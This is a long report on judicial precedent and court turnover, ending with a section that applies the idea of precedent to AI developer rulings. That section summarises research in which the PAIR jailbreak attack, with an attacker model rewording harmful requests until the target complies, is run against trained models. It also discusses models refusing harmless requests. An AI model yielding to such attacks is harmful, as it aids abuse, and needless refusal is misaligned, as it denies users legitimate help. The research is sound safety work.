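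During the American Civil War, Congress made paper money legal tender, so creditors had to accept it in place of gold. On 7 February 1870, the Supreme Court held in *Hepburn v. Griswold*, by four votes to three, that Congress could not do this for debts made before the law passed. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote the opinion, although he had issued the notes as Treasury secretary. The same day, President Ulysses Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley to the two empty seats. On 1 May 1871, in the *Legal Tender Cases*, Strong and Bradley joined the three dissenters from *Hepburn* to overrule that decision by five votes to four.

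Justice Robert Grier's retirement made the difference. He had voted with Chase when the justices first discussed *Hepburn*, but he left the Court a week before it announced the decision. Had he stayed and kept to his vote, Bradley alone could not have changed the outcome. In his 1871 opinion, Strong pointed out that fewer justices had decided *Hepburn* than the law provided for. This was a fair reason to give *Hepburn* less weight, though it would have mattered little if the new justices had agreed with Chase.

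In the *South West Africa* cases, Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League of Nations, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries. South Africa governed what is now Namibia under a League mandate and had imposed apartheid there. In December 1962 the Court held by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case, and rejected South Africa's argument that the two countries had no legal interest in how it treated the territory's people. In July 1966 the judges divided seven to seven. The Court's president, Percy Spender, who had dissented in 1962, used his casting vote to dismiss the case on the ground that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter.

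Spender's side said that the 1962 judgment had concerned only the Court's jurisdiction and that the two countries' legal interest was a separate question about the merits. The dissenters thought the Court had already answered that question. The distinction is weak, since the Court had discussed the countries' legal interest at length in 1962.

The 1966 result depended on which judges were available as well as on which had left. Four of the eight judges in the 1962 majority did not take part in 1966. Two had reached the end of their terms, one had died and one was ill. The old minority had lost one judge, and his successor voted as he had. Three judges who had not sat in 1962 sided with Ethiopia and Liberia, which tied the vote. A fourth, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, might have saved the case, but he had stood aside under pressure from Spender.

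In February 2022 the North Carolina Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the state constitution forbids gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Four Democrats formed the majority, and three Republicans dissented. In the November election Republicans won two of the Democrats' seats, and the new court agreed to rehear the dispute. Justice Anita Earls, one of the two remaining Democrats, objected to the rehearing on the ground that only the court's political composition had changed. In April 2023 the court overruled the decision by five to two, holding that courts cannot judge gerrymandering claims.

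Spriggs and Hansford found that statutory rulings face a lower risk of being overruled, but Wisconsin's supreme court overruled one of its own after only two years. In July 2022 it held by four votes to three that state law did not allow unstaffed drop boxes for absentee ballots. Justice Patience Roggensack, who was in the majority, retired the following year, and voters elected Janet Protasiewicz to her seat. In July 2024 Protasiewicz and the three earlier dissenters overruled the decision, again by four to three.

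| Dispute | First vote | Second vote | Judges who sat both times | Of these, changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper money, 1870 and 1871 | 4–3 | 5–4 | 7 | 0 |
| South West Africa, 1962 and 1966 | 8–7 | 7–7, casting vote | 10 | 0 |
| North Carolina districts, 2022 and 2023 | 4–3 | 5–2 | 5 | 0 |
| Wisconsin drop boxes, 2022 and 2024 | 4–3 | 4–3 | 6 | 0 |
| Compulsory flag salute, 1940 and 1943 | 8–1 | 6–3 | 7 | 3 |

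In the first four disputes, fifteen judges who had been outvoted the first time sat again, and none deferred to the earlier ruling. The ruling would have survived if one of them had deferred in the paper money, South West Africa and Wisconsin cases, or if two had in North Carolina.

These disputes are famous because the courts reversed themselves, so they make precedent look weaker than it is. If enough dissenters had deferred, the second case would have upheld the first and attracted much less attention. In the Australian Senate case, by contrast, two of the three dissenters upheld a four-to-three ruling after one judge had left. Together the examples show that the same kind of change in the bench can lead to either outcome, but not how often each occurs.

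The North Carolina and Wisconsin courts seem to fit the bargaining theories fairly well, but not perfectly. North Carolina's new majority had one vote to spare and could expect to keep control for some years. Wisconsin's had no votes to spare and could have lost control at another election, yet it overruled precedent anyway. Judges who win hard-fought elections may also think that voters sent them to change the law, which an appointed judge cannot say as easily.

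The flag salute cases are different because some of the sitting judges changed their minds. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory salute by eight votes to one, with Justice Harlan Stone dissenting. The children in the case were Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe saluting a flag is idolatry. After the decision, mobs in many towns attacked Witnesses, and schools expelled more of their children. In a 1942 case about licence fees for selling religious pamphlets, Justices Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy said they had been wrong in *Gobitis*.

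When *Barnette* reached the Court in 1943, the new justices Robert Jackson and Wiley Rutledge joined Stone and the three justices who had changed their minds to strike down the compulsory flag salute by six to three. The reversal needed both groups, but more of the votes came from the justices who had changed their minds than from the new ones.

The three judges who first heard *Barnette*, in 1942, already expected the Supreme Court to abandon *Gobitis*, and they refused to apply it although the Court had not overruled it. Judge John Parker, writing for the three, noted that seven of the justices who decided *Gobitis* were still on the Court and that four of those seven had publicly called it unsound.

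## Whether the rulings of departed judges deserve to be followed

The outvoted judges who refused to defer in the paper money, South West Africa, North Carolina and Wisconsin disputes did something wrong only if judges have some obligation to follow rulings they think mistaken. Some American lawyers deny that judges have any such obligation in constitutional cases. On their view, an American judge who followed a constitutional ruling he thought mistaken, as Gibbs and Stephen did in 1977, would be violating the Constitution.

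### The argument from a judge's duty

The argument is short:

1. A judge must decide cases according to the law.
2. A mistaken ruling misstates the law.
3. So a judge who follows a ruling she believes mistaken fails in her duty.

Lawson (1994) based his argument in *The Constitutional Case Against Precedent* on *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court explained why it may disregard an unconstitutional statute. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that courts decide cases by law and that the Constitution is the highest law, so a statute that conflicts with it must give way, even if Congress thought the statute valid or people had planned around it. Lawson saw no reason to treat a court's past decisions more gently. A statute has the backing of two elected houses, while a ruling may have the backing of five judges, so a ruling that conflicts with the Constitution must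 give way too.

Lawson limited his claim to how federal courts treat their own earlier rulings on the Constitution. He thought judges could follow an old opinion if it persuaded them, just as they might follow a persuasive newspaper column. He also thought the parties to a finished case must obey the judgment even if it was wrong, because the power to decide cases includes the power to end them.

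Lawson dealt briefly with the usual defence that precedent keeps the law stable and saves effort. He replied that this shows, at most, that a well-designed constitution would tell judges to follow precedent. He spent longer on an argument from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts "the judicial Power". British judges already treated precedents as a source of law when Americans adopted that phrase, so the phrase may include the practice. Lawson accepted that it might, but the judicial power also includes applying statutes, and nobody infers from this that a statute can override the Constitution.

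Paulsen (2005), in *The Intrinsically Corrupting Influence of Precedent*, argued that a theory of stare decisis corrupts any theory of interpretation a judge combines it with. An originalist judge, for example, believes that the Constitution means what its ratifiers understood it to mean. If she follows a ruling that departs from their understanding, she undermines her reason for being an originalist. *Originalism, Popular Sovereignty, and Reverse Stare Decisis* describes the resulting dilemma. Enforcing the original meaning everywhere would probably reverse countless precedents, but keeping them gives up the popular authority that originalists claim for judicial review.

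Lawson thought other theories faced the same problem. A judge who believes that constitutional meaning evolves with society still has to decide what to do about a ruling that gets today's meaning wrong. The only theories that avoid the problem are those in which the right answer is whatever judges currently say it is, but under those theories it is hard to see why judges should be able to strike down laws made by others.

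The argument's most prominent supporter on the bench is Justice Clarence Thomas. In *Gamble v. United States*, the Court kept the rule that a state and the federal government may each prosecute someone for the same act. Thomas (2019) agreed with that result but wrote separately to reject the Court's approach to precedent. Like Justice Douglas in 1949, he appealed to the judge's oath to support the Constitution. He thought precedent had made sense for English judges because their decisions were the best evidence of unwritten customs, whereas federal judges mostly apply written texts. He would correct every "demonstrably erroneous" decision, whether it interpreted a statute or the Constitution, no matter how much people had relied on it.

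### When the text allows two answers

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because some legal questions have no single right answer that a ruling could get wrong. Thomas took the phrase "demonstrably erroneous" from a 2001 article by the law professor Caleb Nelson, who argued that written laws leave a range of possible readings within which careful readers can disagree. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton expected courts to settle such questions case by case, which they called "liquidating" the meaning of the law.

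If the text allows two readings and an earlier court picked one, a later judge who adopts the other is replacing one permissible choice with another, not correcting a misstatement of the law. Nelson thought it reasonable to require a special justification for the change, such as evidence that the first choice had proved unworkable. His argument fits Stephen's vote in the 1977 Senate case well, since Stephen had said that people might read the constitutional words differently.

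Thomas accepted only half of this. He wrote that a court may keep or drop an earlier reading if it was permissible, but must drop it if it was impermissible. So Thomas thinks a later judge never has to follow a ruling of her own court that she would not have made.

Lawson answered the indeterminacy objection by saying that his argument still holds wherever there is a right answer, even if such cases are rare. That is correct, but a judge also has to be able to recognize those cases. Stanford Law School (2019) points to *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt*, decided shortly before *Gamble*, in which Thomas, writing for five justices, overruled a 1979 decision that had let people sue a state in another state's courts. Nobody claimed that the text dictated this result. Thomas relied on what he said was well settled at the founding, and the other four justices disputed his history.

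Very few errors in contested constitutional cases are demonstrable if a demonstration has to convince competent people who start out sceptical. But if it only has to convince the judge who offers it, the word "demonstrably" places almost no limit on which precedents that judge can call wrong. Thomas complained in *Gamble* that the usual factors for overruling let any five justices justify whatever they want, and his own test seems open to the same complaint.

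### Whether precedent is itself part of the law

In *Stare Decisis and the Constitution* (2001), Fallon rejected the second premise for a different reason. He thought a mistaken ruling can become part of the law.

Fallon agreed with Lawson on one important point, that stare decisis needs some basis in the Constitution. If it were only a judge-made policy, judges could not use it to reach results the Constitution forbids. Paulsen had argued in 2000 that Congress could abolish stare decisis by statute, perhaps for abortion cases alone, because the Court itself calls the practice a policy. Fallon replied that a mere policy would have been unlawful all along. He also doubted that Congress could order the Court to treat its precedents as unbreakable, and saw no reason why it could order the Court to ignore them.

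Fallon found some of the necessary basis in history. In *The Federalist* No. 78, written to urge ratification of the Constitution, Hamilton said that judges must be "bound down by strict rules and precedents" to avoid "an arbitrary discretion". (Thomas quotes "arbitrary discretion" twice in *Gamble* but omits the reference to precedents.) But Fallon conceded that many of the founders expected judges to play a much smaller part in constitutional disputes, and stare decisis was fairly new at the time.

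His main argument begins with why the Constitution is binding, even though few living Americans have consented to it. He argued that it is law because officials and most citizens accept it as law and because it is reasonably just. They have also accepted the practice of following precedent since close to the beginning of the republic. If acceptance can make a document law, it can do the same for a practice, at least one that the document's words allow. A judge who follows a settled ruling is then applying the law, even if the ruling was originally a mistake.

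Fallon admitted that this argument is partly circular, since it defends a legal practice by saying that lawyers have long practised it. The same is true of any argument that rests the Constitution's authority on acceptance, so Lawson can't easily use the circularity against him. Appealing to the judge's oath doesn't help Lawson either, because the dispute is about whether the Constitution, properly understood, lets her follow precedent.

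I think Fallon's argument succeeds against the claim that stare decisis is unlawful, but it gives little guidance on how much weight a precedent should have. The public has probably accepted certain results, such as the rule that votes must count equally, far more than any theory about when judges should overrule. Fallon supported only a presumption in favor of precedent. He would have the Court overrule severely misguided decisions, and he thought entrenchment gives little protection to a morally indefensible practice. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, South Carolina's lawyer defended school segregation partly by arguing that it was entrenched.

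Acceptance of stare decisis can also fade. Fallon wrote in 2001 that he knew of no justice who had persistently questioned its legitimacy. Thomas's opinion in *Gamble* comes close to doing so.

Fallon lists doctrines that would be in doubt if judges took Lawson's advice, including the application of the Bill of Rights to the states, equal protection against the federal government, and the validity of various regulatory agencies. Lawson would not necessarily regard that as an objection. He thought one could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that paper money is unconstitutional if its holders cannot exchange it for precious metal, and he expected courts to keep ignoring the proof. He mainly wanted judges to admit that they were putting expediency first.

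### Rule by the dead

A separate complaint is that dead judges should not govern living people, even when their rulings were reasonable readings of the law. Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine made this complaint more generally in the founding era, when they denied that one generation could bind the next.

The complaint that dead judges should not bind the living applies equally to constitutions and many statutes. The people who ratified the US Constitution are dead, and so are the legislators who passed many of the statutes still in force. A judge who overrules a 1973 decision to restore the original meaning of an 1868 amendment is still following dead people, who acted more than a century earlier. Anyone who makes this complaint only about precedent therefore needs a reason to treat judges differently.

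Ratifiers and legislators had authority to make law, so even a foolish statute binds. Judges claim only to apply the law, so their rulings arguably bind only as far as they are right. But this repeats Lawson's argument and has the same difficulties with unclear texts and accepted practices.

A better reason is that living voters can hardly ever undo constitutional rulings. Courts give this reason for protecting those rulings less than statutory ones. Thomas rejects that distinction. He argues that a judge's duty to apply the law doesn't depend on how easy the law is to change.

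In another respect dead judges have less power than dead legislators. A supreme court can drop an old ruling whenever enough of its present members wish, so the rulings of departed judges stand only as long as living ones allow. The complaint about rule by the dead was therefore a strong objection to the House of Lords' practice between 1898 and 1966, when it refused to overrule its own past decisions, but it is much weaker against a presumption that a majority of the court can overcome.

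### Litigants who never had a hearing

Precedent may deny people the chance to change a judge's mind. *Stare Decisis and Due Process* (Barrett, 2003), which Amy Coney Barrett wrote as a law professor before she joined the Supreme Court, examines this problem. The Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles people to a hearing before a court deprives them of life, liberty or property, so a finding in one lawsuit ordinarily can't bind someone who took no part in it. Yet precedent routinely binds people who took no part in the case that set it.

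Barrett gives the example of a deadline for claiming a tax refund. An appeals court decides in one taxpayer's case that a claim is on time only if the tax authority receives it by the deadline. The next taxpayer has excellent arguments that posting it by the deadline should be enough. She can argue that her case is different, but a panel of the same court will not consider whether the first decision was right. The court considered her issue only once, in a case she may never have heard of, and the judges who decided it may since have retired. One federal appeals court announced that it "would not welcome" more appeals on a point it had settled.

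The conventional answer is that stare decisis is flexible, so a later litigant can always ask the court to correct its error. Barrett agreed in theory but found that courts, especially the appeals courts, were often inflexible in practice. She wanted courts to keep precedent but apply it flexibly enough that a litigant with a good argument has a real chance.

One could object that statutes also bind people who had no hearing. Barrett answered that courts, unlike legislatures, can act only by deciding cases between particular parties, and that this gives the parties a right to be heard. I find this only partly convincing, because the second taxpayer is complaining about a general rule, which affects her in the same way whoever made it. But the argument still shows why a court should be careful with a ruling it made after hearing only a poor case for the losing side. The argument matters less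 in the Supreme Court, which mostly chooses questions that are open or that it wants to reconsider.

### The rule of law and the court as one institution

"Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law", a 2012 article by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, gives perhaps the most careful defence of precedent. Waldron builds up the duty to follow precedent in layers, starting with the judge who decides the first case. He argues that she should work out a general rule from the existing law and decide the case under it, rather than simply pick a winner, because people are entitled to live under general rules.

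However, one judge cannot make a rule general on her own. When Jo let Emma stay up because Emma was nine, she meant to apply a rule about children of nine and over. If Jack ignores that rule the next night, Jo has only let Emma watch television. Waldron therefore argues that later judges share responsibility for making the rule general, and should treat the earlier decision as having laid it down. He also appeals to constancy, because people cannot plan their lives around law that changes too often.

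But a new rule can be just as general as the old one. If a court openly overrules a decision and applies the replacement to everyone from then on, the only remaining objection is from constancy, which counts mainly against frequent change and hardly against one overruling after sixty years. So Waldron's account supports a strong duty not to ignore a ruling, or to distinguish it on grounds the judge herself doesn't believe, but only a modest duty not to overrule it. Even the modest duty weakens if the first judge failed to do her own part by making up a rule with no basis in existing law.

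Randy Kozel, the law professor who bases precedent on the principle that rules bind officials too, argues in *Settled Versus Right* (2017) that precedent allows the Supreme Court to speak as one lasting institution, whoever its members are. The justices disagree about how to read the Constitution, so a justice who asks whether an old ruling was well reasoned will judge it by her own method. Barrett's *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* (2013) quotes an article in which Kozel wrote that precedents are "neither good nor bad" until an interpretive method makes them so. He would therefore have justices disregard the quality of a ruling's reasoning when deciding whether to overrule it, and rely on things that justices of every school can assess, such as whether the rule works and whether its factual assumptions were true.

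This is the strongest duty that any of these defences supports, and it would have changed the result in most of the recent American overrulings. Its drawback is that a justice may have to keep a terrible ruling that is clear and easy to apply. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, for example, was not hard to apply, so a justice who thought its reasoning monstrous would have needed another ground for overruling it, such as later evidence of the harm segregation does. Kozel has acknowledged that too much deference forces a society to live with pervasive misapplications of its constitution.

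Vermeule's warning about advice addressed to whole courts applies here too. The duty is plausible for a bench that has adopted it together, but much less plausible for one justice acting alone.

### Dworkin's chain novel

Ronald Dworkin, in *Law's Empire* (1986), compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Each has to read the earlier chapters and continue the story in the way that makes the whole book as good as it can be. He may take the plot somewhere new, but he can't write as if he had been handed a blank page. Gibbs used almost the same image when he refused to treat the pages of the law reports as blank.

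On Dworkin's view, a judge looks for principles that fit most past decisions and justify them morally, then applies those principles to the new case. He thought this mattered because a government should treat all its citizens according to one coherent set of principles. Departed judges have a claim on her because she is continuing a body of law that they helped write.

Dworkin allowed judges to reject some past decisions as mistakes, because no interpretation could make sense of them all. This makes his theory more sensible but gives any single ruling much less protection. A skilful judge can usually make a ruling she dislikes look like one of the mistakes, as the rival lines of cases in *Lawrence v. Texas* suggest.

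The chain novel analogy gives judges a much stronger reason to follow a principle that runs through many areas of law than to follow an isolated decision. Their duty to follow a ruling ends if it no longer fits the cases around it, or if no decent principle could justify it. The analogy is also limited, because a judge who faithfully extends a bad principle may send people to prison, while an author who faithfully continues a bad novel wastes some readers' time.

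### Treating like cases alike

Equal treatment is a simpler reason for following precedent, and people often find it persuasive without legal training. Patrick Irvine, the California bookmaker, lost his appeal in 1954 even though police had hidden a microphone in his bedroom. If the Court had freed another bookmaker on the same facts a year later, Irvine could fairly have asked what he had done to deserve worse, and a change of judges would have been a weak answer.

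But if the first decision was unjust, repeating it adds a second injustice. Irvine gains nothing when a court upholds another man's conviction, and few people would say that a court owes it to someone it wrongly jailed to jail the next person too. FindLaw's *How Should the Supreme Court Weigh Its Own Precedent* observes that the Court repudiated its own errors in some of its most respected decisions, including *Brown*.

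Whether following precedent treats people equally also depends on whom one compares. A court that followed *Plessy* treated each black passenger the same way as the last one, but treated all of them worse than white passengers. They were asking for equality with white passengers, and consistency with earlier rulings was a poor substitute for that.

The argument is much better where several answers would be acceptable. There may be no single correct sum for the loss of a finger, but once a court has awarded one person £20,000, it should have a reason for giving the next person £5,000. In such cases consistency is a large part of fairness, so the duty to follow earlier decisions is strong, though it disappears when the ruling itself wrongs the person it is applied to.

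### Reliance

The argument that courts should follow precedent because people have relied on it does not depend on special respect for departed judges. If a company signed a thirty-year lease because a court had said such leases were valid, overturning that ruling will harm the company whether or not the first judges were wise. The court owes its duty to the people who relied on the ruling, and that duty ends when they no longer stand to lose much. The argument is therefore strong for some property and contract rulings and weak for many others.

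Reliance is a circular justification for the whole practice, because people rely on rulings when they expect courts to follow them. If courts reconsidered everything, sensible people would write contracts that allowed for it. Reliance is therefore no reason for a new country to adopt stare decisis, though it is a reason for a country that already follows it not to abandon it suddenly. Courts can also sometimes protect people in other ways, such as by applying a new rule only to future conduct.

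In 2003, Barrett thought reliance should count seriously when the earlier court had chosen one reasonable reading of a text over another, and far less when the ruling clearly went beyond the text. Thomas gives reliance no weight when a ruling is demonstrably wrong. He also argues that his approach would make the law more predictable, because a clear rule based on the text's meaning would replace a malleable list of factors.

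His own experience in *Gamble* suggests otherwise. In 2016 he joined an opinion questioning the rule on double prosecutions. By 2019 he had studied the history further, found that it presented "knotty issues", and concluded he could not say the rule was wrong. If a Supreme Court justice needs that much study to work out what a text originally meant, a defendant's lawyer cannot safely predict the answer.

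### The votes of departed judges as evidence

An old ruling may also deserve respect because many judges have considered the question, and one new judge is less likely to be right than all of them together. Thomas quotes James Kent, an early American legal writer, who described the common law as the product of "many ages of wise and observing men". Thomas thinks this applies to common law and not to written texts, but a difficult text seems to give just as good a reason to ask what other people think it means.

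The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when it makes sense to trust a majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the right one, independently of the others. The majority on a court of nine judges is then right about 73% of the time, and the majority on a court of 25 about 85%.

A newcomer can use the same assumptions to work out how much to trust a particular ruling. Each vote for the ruling multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. If the odds start out even, a ruling by *m* votes to *n* is right with odds of 1.5^(m−n) to 1. A newcomer who disagrees counts as one more opposing vote, so she divides the odds by 1.5 again.

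| Earlier vote | Chance the ruling is right | Chance after the newcomer counts her own disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 77% | 69% |
| 7–2 | 88% | 84% |
| 9–0 | 97% | 96% |

If these assumptions held, a newcomer who disagreed with a unanimous ruling should nearly always defer to it, but her opinion would exactly cancel out a one-vote majority. In the Australian Senate case, the eight judges who considered the law in 1975 or 1977 split evenly on whether it was valid. Their combined votes therefore gave Gibbs and Stephen no reason to keep the 1975 ruling, so they needed one of the other defences. The split over the American limits on coordinated party spending was nearly as even. If we count each justice once, eight voted to uphold the limits in 2001 or 2026 and nine voted to strike them down.

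Treating judges as independent of one another overstates the case for precedent, because they attend similar law schools, read the same briefs and persuade each other in conference. A deeper problem, which Adrian Vermeule raised in *Law and the Limits of Reason* (2009), is that a judge who follows a ruling because it is a precedent adds no judgment of her own about whether it is right. If five later benches reaffirm a decision out of deference, they add no evidence in its favour to what the first bench provided. So the more faithfully judges follow precedent, the less a ruling's long survival counts as evidence that it is right. Vermeule also pointed out that if the number of minds is what counts, a legislature with several hundred members has a better claim to deference than a court.

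Agreement among earlier judges is a useful but limited reason for deference. A new judge should give real weight to a ruling that many judges reached independently, especially if they usually disagree with one another. She should give much less to one that a narrow majority handed down and later judges have merely cited. The earlier judges' agreement also loses its value as evidence if she knows something they did not.

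### Loyalty to one's own past opinions

Most judges who vote consistently over the years are following personal precedent, that is, their own stated views, as Mason, Jacobs and Murphy did in 1977. Richard Re argued in "Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court" (2023) that personal precedent plays, and should play, a central part in the Court's work.

A judge who has published her view of a rule can't easily adjust it to suit a litigant she likes, and lawyers can plan around what she has said. She can still change her mind, but she has to do it publicly, as Black, Douglas and Murphy did about the flag salute.

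Personal precedent can also work against the court's precedent. After the Supreme Court upheld the death penalty in the 1970s, Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall dissented from that view more than 2,100 times, according to a count that Barrett cites. By the standard of stare decisis, they were refusing to accept a settled ruling, but they were also being faithful to their own past opinions. Personal precedent lasts only until the judge leaves, so a court that depends on it will look very stable while its membership lasts, then change abruptly when several judges leave.

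### Barrett's case for a weak presumption

Barrett argued in 2013 that the Court's fairly weak presumption in favour of constitutional precedents is a sensible way for justices to live with lasting disagreements. She distinguished two kinds of error, one of which is illustrated by a 2009 case. The Court was reconsidering a 1981 decision that had let police search a car after arresting someone who had recently been in it. The justices disagreed about whether that decision had correctly applied an earlier case, but they broadly agreed on what a correct application would involve.

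In 2005, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled a 1989 decision and barred the death penalty for juveniles. The two majorities disagreed about whether judges should use their own judgment to decide if a punishment is excessive. In such a dispute, calling the old ruling an error mostly means the new majority reads the Constitution differently.

Barrett thought it unrealistic to expect justices to give up their deepest beliefs about the Constitution because an earlier majority held different ones. She later noted in *Originalism and Stare Decisis* that for an originalist the choice can involve more than weighing the advantages and disadvantages of change. A very strong rule of precedent would also let whichever side won first make its method permanent. But with no presumption in favor of precedent, every new majority could discard its predecessors' work without explanation. A weak presumption lets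 new justices overrule, but they have to explain why the old approach was wrong, consider who relied on it, and be confident enough to justify the disruption.

Originalists have the firmest standard for identifying mistakes, so they might be expected to overrule most often. Figures that Barrett takes from the law professor Michael Gerhardt support this, though the differences are smaller than one might guess. Over the last eleven years of Rehnquist's time as chief justice, Thomas called for the Court to overrule a precedent about 2.1 times a year and Scalia about 1.8 times. Kennedy and O'Connor, who were not originalists, did so nearly as often as Scalia. Ginsburg did so least often, once a year.

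Barrett also answered the charge that overrulings are merely politics. If the new majority's votes are political, she argued, the old majority's presumably were too, and a political decision by departed judges deserves no special deference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the new judges are partisan. It is less effective against Kozel, who could accept that both majorities were sincere, or that neither was, and still want the Court to avoid changing the law with each set of appointments.

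She was not much worried about instability, because other features of the system do much to prevent it. Lower courts must obey the Supreme Court, the justices choose which questions to hear and generally stick to what the parties have asked, and life tenure means the bench usually changes slowly. These features protect most rulings most of the time, but they do little for a controversial ruling once a majority opposes it and a litigant asks the Court to overrule it.

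The presumption itself has a similar limit. It makes a justice ask whether she is sure enough to overrule a precedent, and Barrett thought the precedent should stand if she is not. So it protects rulings that new justices have doubts about overruling, but a justice who has spent her career thinking a ruling was wrong is unlikely to have such doubts.

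## Developers' rulings as case law for AI models

Companies that build AI models also face turnover. They often replace a model within months, and users expect much of what the company decided about its behaviour to carry over to the next one. Some researchers have proposed that models take guidance from decided cases as well as from general principles, mostly because written principles are vague. A body of cases could also outlast the models it guides.

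*Alignment* is the task of getting AI models to act on human wishes and values. In one common method, Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles and trains the model to use them to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic, the AI company that invented the method, has experimented with a principle as broad as doing what is good for humanity. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the company's researchers admitting that such a principle leaves interpretation to the AI system.

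A decided case is more definite than a general principle such as "be helpful but avoid harm." If a company rules that its model should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, whoever trains the next model knows at least one thing the principle requires. In this report, a *developer ruling* is a decision of this kind, and a *successor model* is one that the company releases to replace an earlier model.

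### Building a body of cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for collecting such cases and tried parts of it on requests for legal advice.

1. They gathered 33 hard questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a company that makes free mobile games, and sells its users' data, asked what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. They held six online workshops with twenty legal experts, who discussed which kind of answer would suit each question: a warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice or a follow-up question. For the games company, the experts wanted to know where it operated and whether its users included children.
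3. They had GPT-4 rewrite the questions, changing one relevant fact at a time. In one version of the games question the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they share it with the company.
4. Members of the public would then rate each kind of answer for appropriateness and possible harm, and correct any rewritten question that made no sense.

A developer can train a model on the finished collection of cases, or keep the cases in a separate file and retrieve the most similar ones whenever a new question comes in. Feng and colleagues point out that their procedure does not depend on any particular model, so a company could use the same cases with a successor model. Their paper proposes the procedure and gives examples, but it does not measure whether the cases improve a model's behavior.

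The ratings record outcomes without reasons. This matters if a later decision-maker is supposed to inherit a ranking of reasons, as in Horty's reason model. The rewritten questions partly make up for this. If people approve of specific advice but stop approving when the users include children, the company can infer that the presence of children was the reason.

### Chen and Zhang's experiments

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested the later steps, finding the relevant cases and applying them. They first posted the paper in 2023, and the figures here come from the 2025 version. For each new case, their software retrieved the fifteen past cases closest to it in meaning. A person or a language model then marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The outcomes of the precedents determined the decision, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

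The study used two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit communities. The other was to rate, from one to five, how toxic members of a particular group would find a social media post. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers, and also used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced several times. For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from the communities' published rules or the rating guidelines. The right answer was the real moderators' decision in the first task and the group's average rating in the second.

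| Group whose decisions they had to match | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
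| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

After the human participants had marked their precedents, Chen and Zhang also asked them for a final decision of their own, which could ignore what they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. So seeing the old cases was not enough, and people improved when the procedure held them to the outcomes of cases they had called similar, even when they would have decided otherwise.

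That is a small-scale version of stare decisis, in a rare experiment that compared results with and without it. It did not always help. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people judge one another's quarrels, the free decisions beat the written rules by 20 points, but the binding ones did not. Chen and Zhang suspect this has to do with the moderators' tendency to be lenient about doubtful comments.

The human experiment was small, and the figure for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments. A more basic limit is that accuracy here means agreement with the moderators' actual decisions. That is a sensible measure for a forum that wants consistent moderation, but by the same measure *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as an error. Chen and Zhang's procedure has no step for overruling, because it treats every past decision as correct.

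The full set of cases would not fit into the model's input, so the researchers used software to question the model about one past case at a time and work out the decision from its answers. The model could not depart from a precedent once it had marked it, so they did not test how a model free to do so would behave.

### Training on cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared cases and rules as training material. OpenAI trains some of its models to reason through detailed safety rules before they answer. Jin and colleagues suspected that a long rulebook makes a model rigid. In their example, a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse to help a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts itself.

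Researchers trained two small open models on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a response. In one version, the reasoning in the response drew on detailed rules. In another, it drew on short general rules and a few illustrative cases. In a third, the response was a flat refusal with no reasoning. The researchers then attacked the models with PAIR, a technique in which a second model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target model complies.

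| Training | Successful attacks, LLaMA-3-8B | Successful attacks, Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Flat refusals | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| Short rules and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |

Cases did better than detailed rules for both models, though by only just over a point for Deepthought. The models trained with cases also gave more help with harmless questions in which an alarming word can trigger a refusal, such as how to "eliminate jobs at my company". Flat refusals blocked far more attacks on Deepthought but made both models much less helpful. Jin and colleagues then developed another method, in which a model learns from safety reasoning it generates itself, and report that it improved safety and reduced needless refusals.

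Some of this benefit may have come from dropping the long rulebook rather than from adding cases, since the version with cases also had much shorter rules. When Jin and colleagues put the material into the models' instructions instead of their training, cases again did better than detailed rules, but both made the LLaMA models easier to attack. For LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR's success rate rose from 44% with no added instructions to 72% with cases and 78% with rules.

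These cases also differ from precedents in that nobody with authority over the models decided them, and a model wrote much of the reasoning. They are more like worked problems in a textbook, which help a student learn a method but do not commit anyone to anything.

### Agreeing with a ruling and following it

Caputo argues that training data plays the same role for an AI model as precedent does for a judge. A judge looks for patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, while a model picks up patterns from its training data and extends them to a new request. When those patterns support more than one answer, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers use alignment to steer the model towards one answer.

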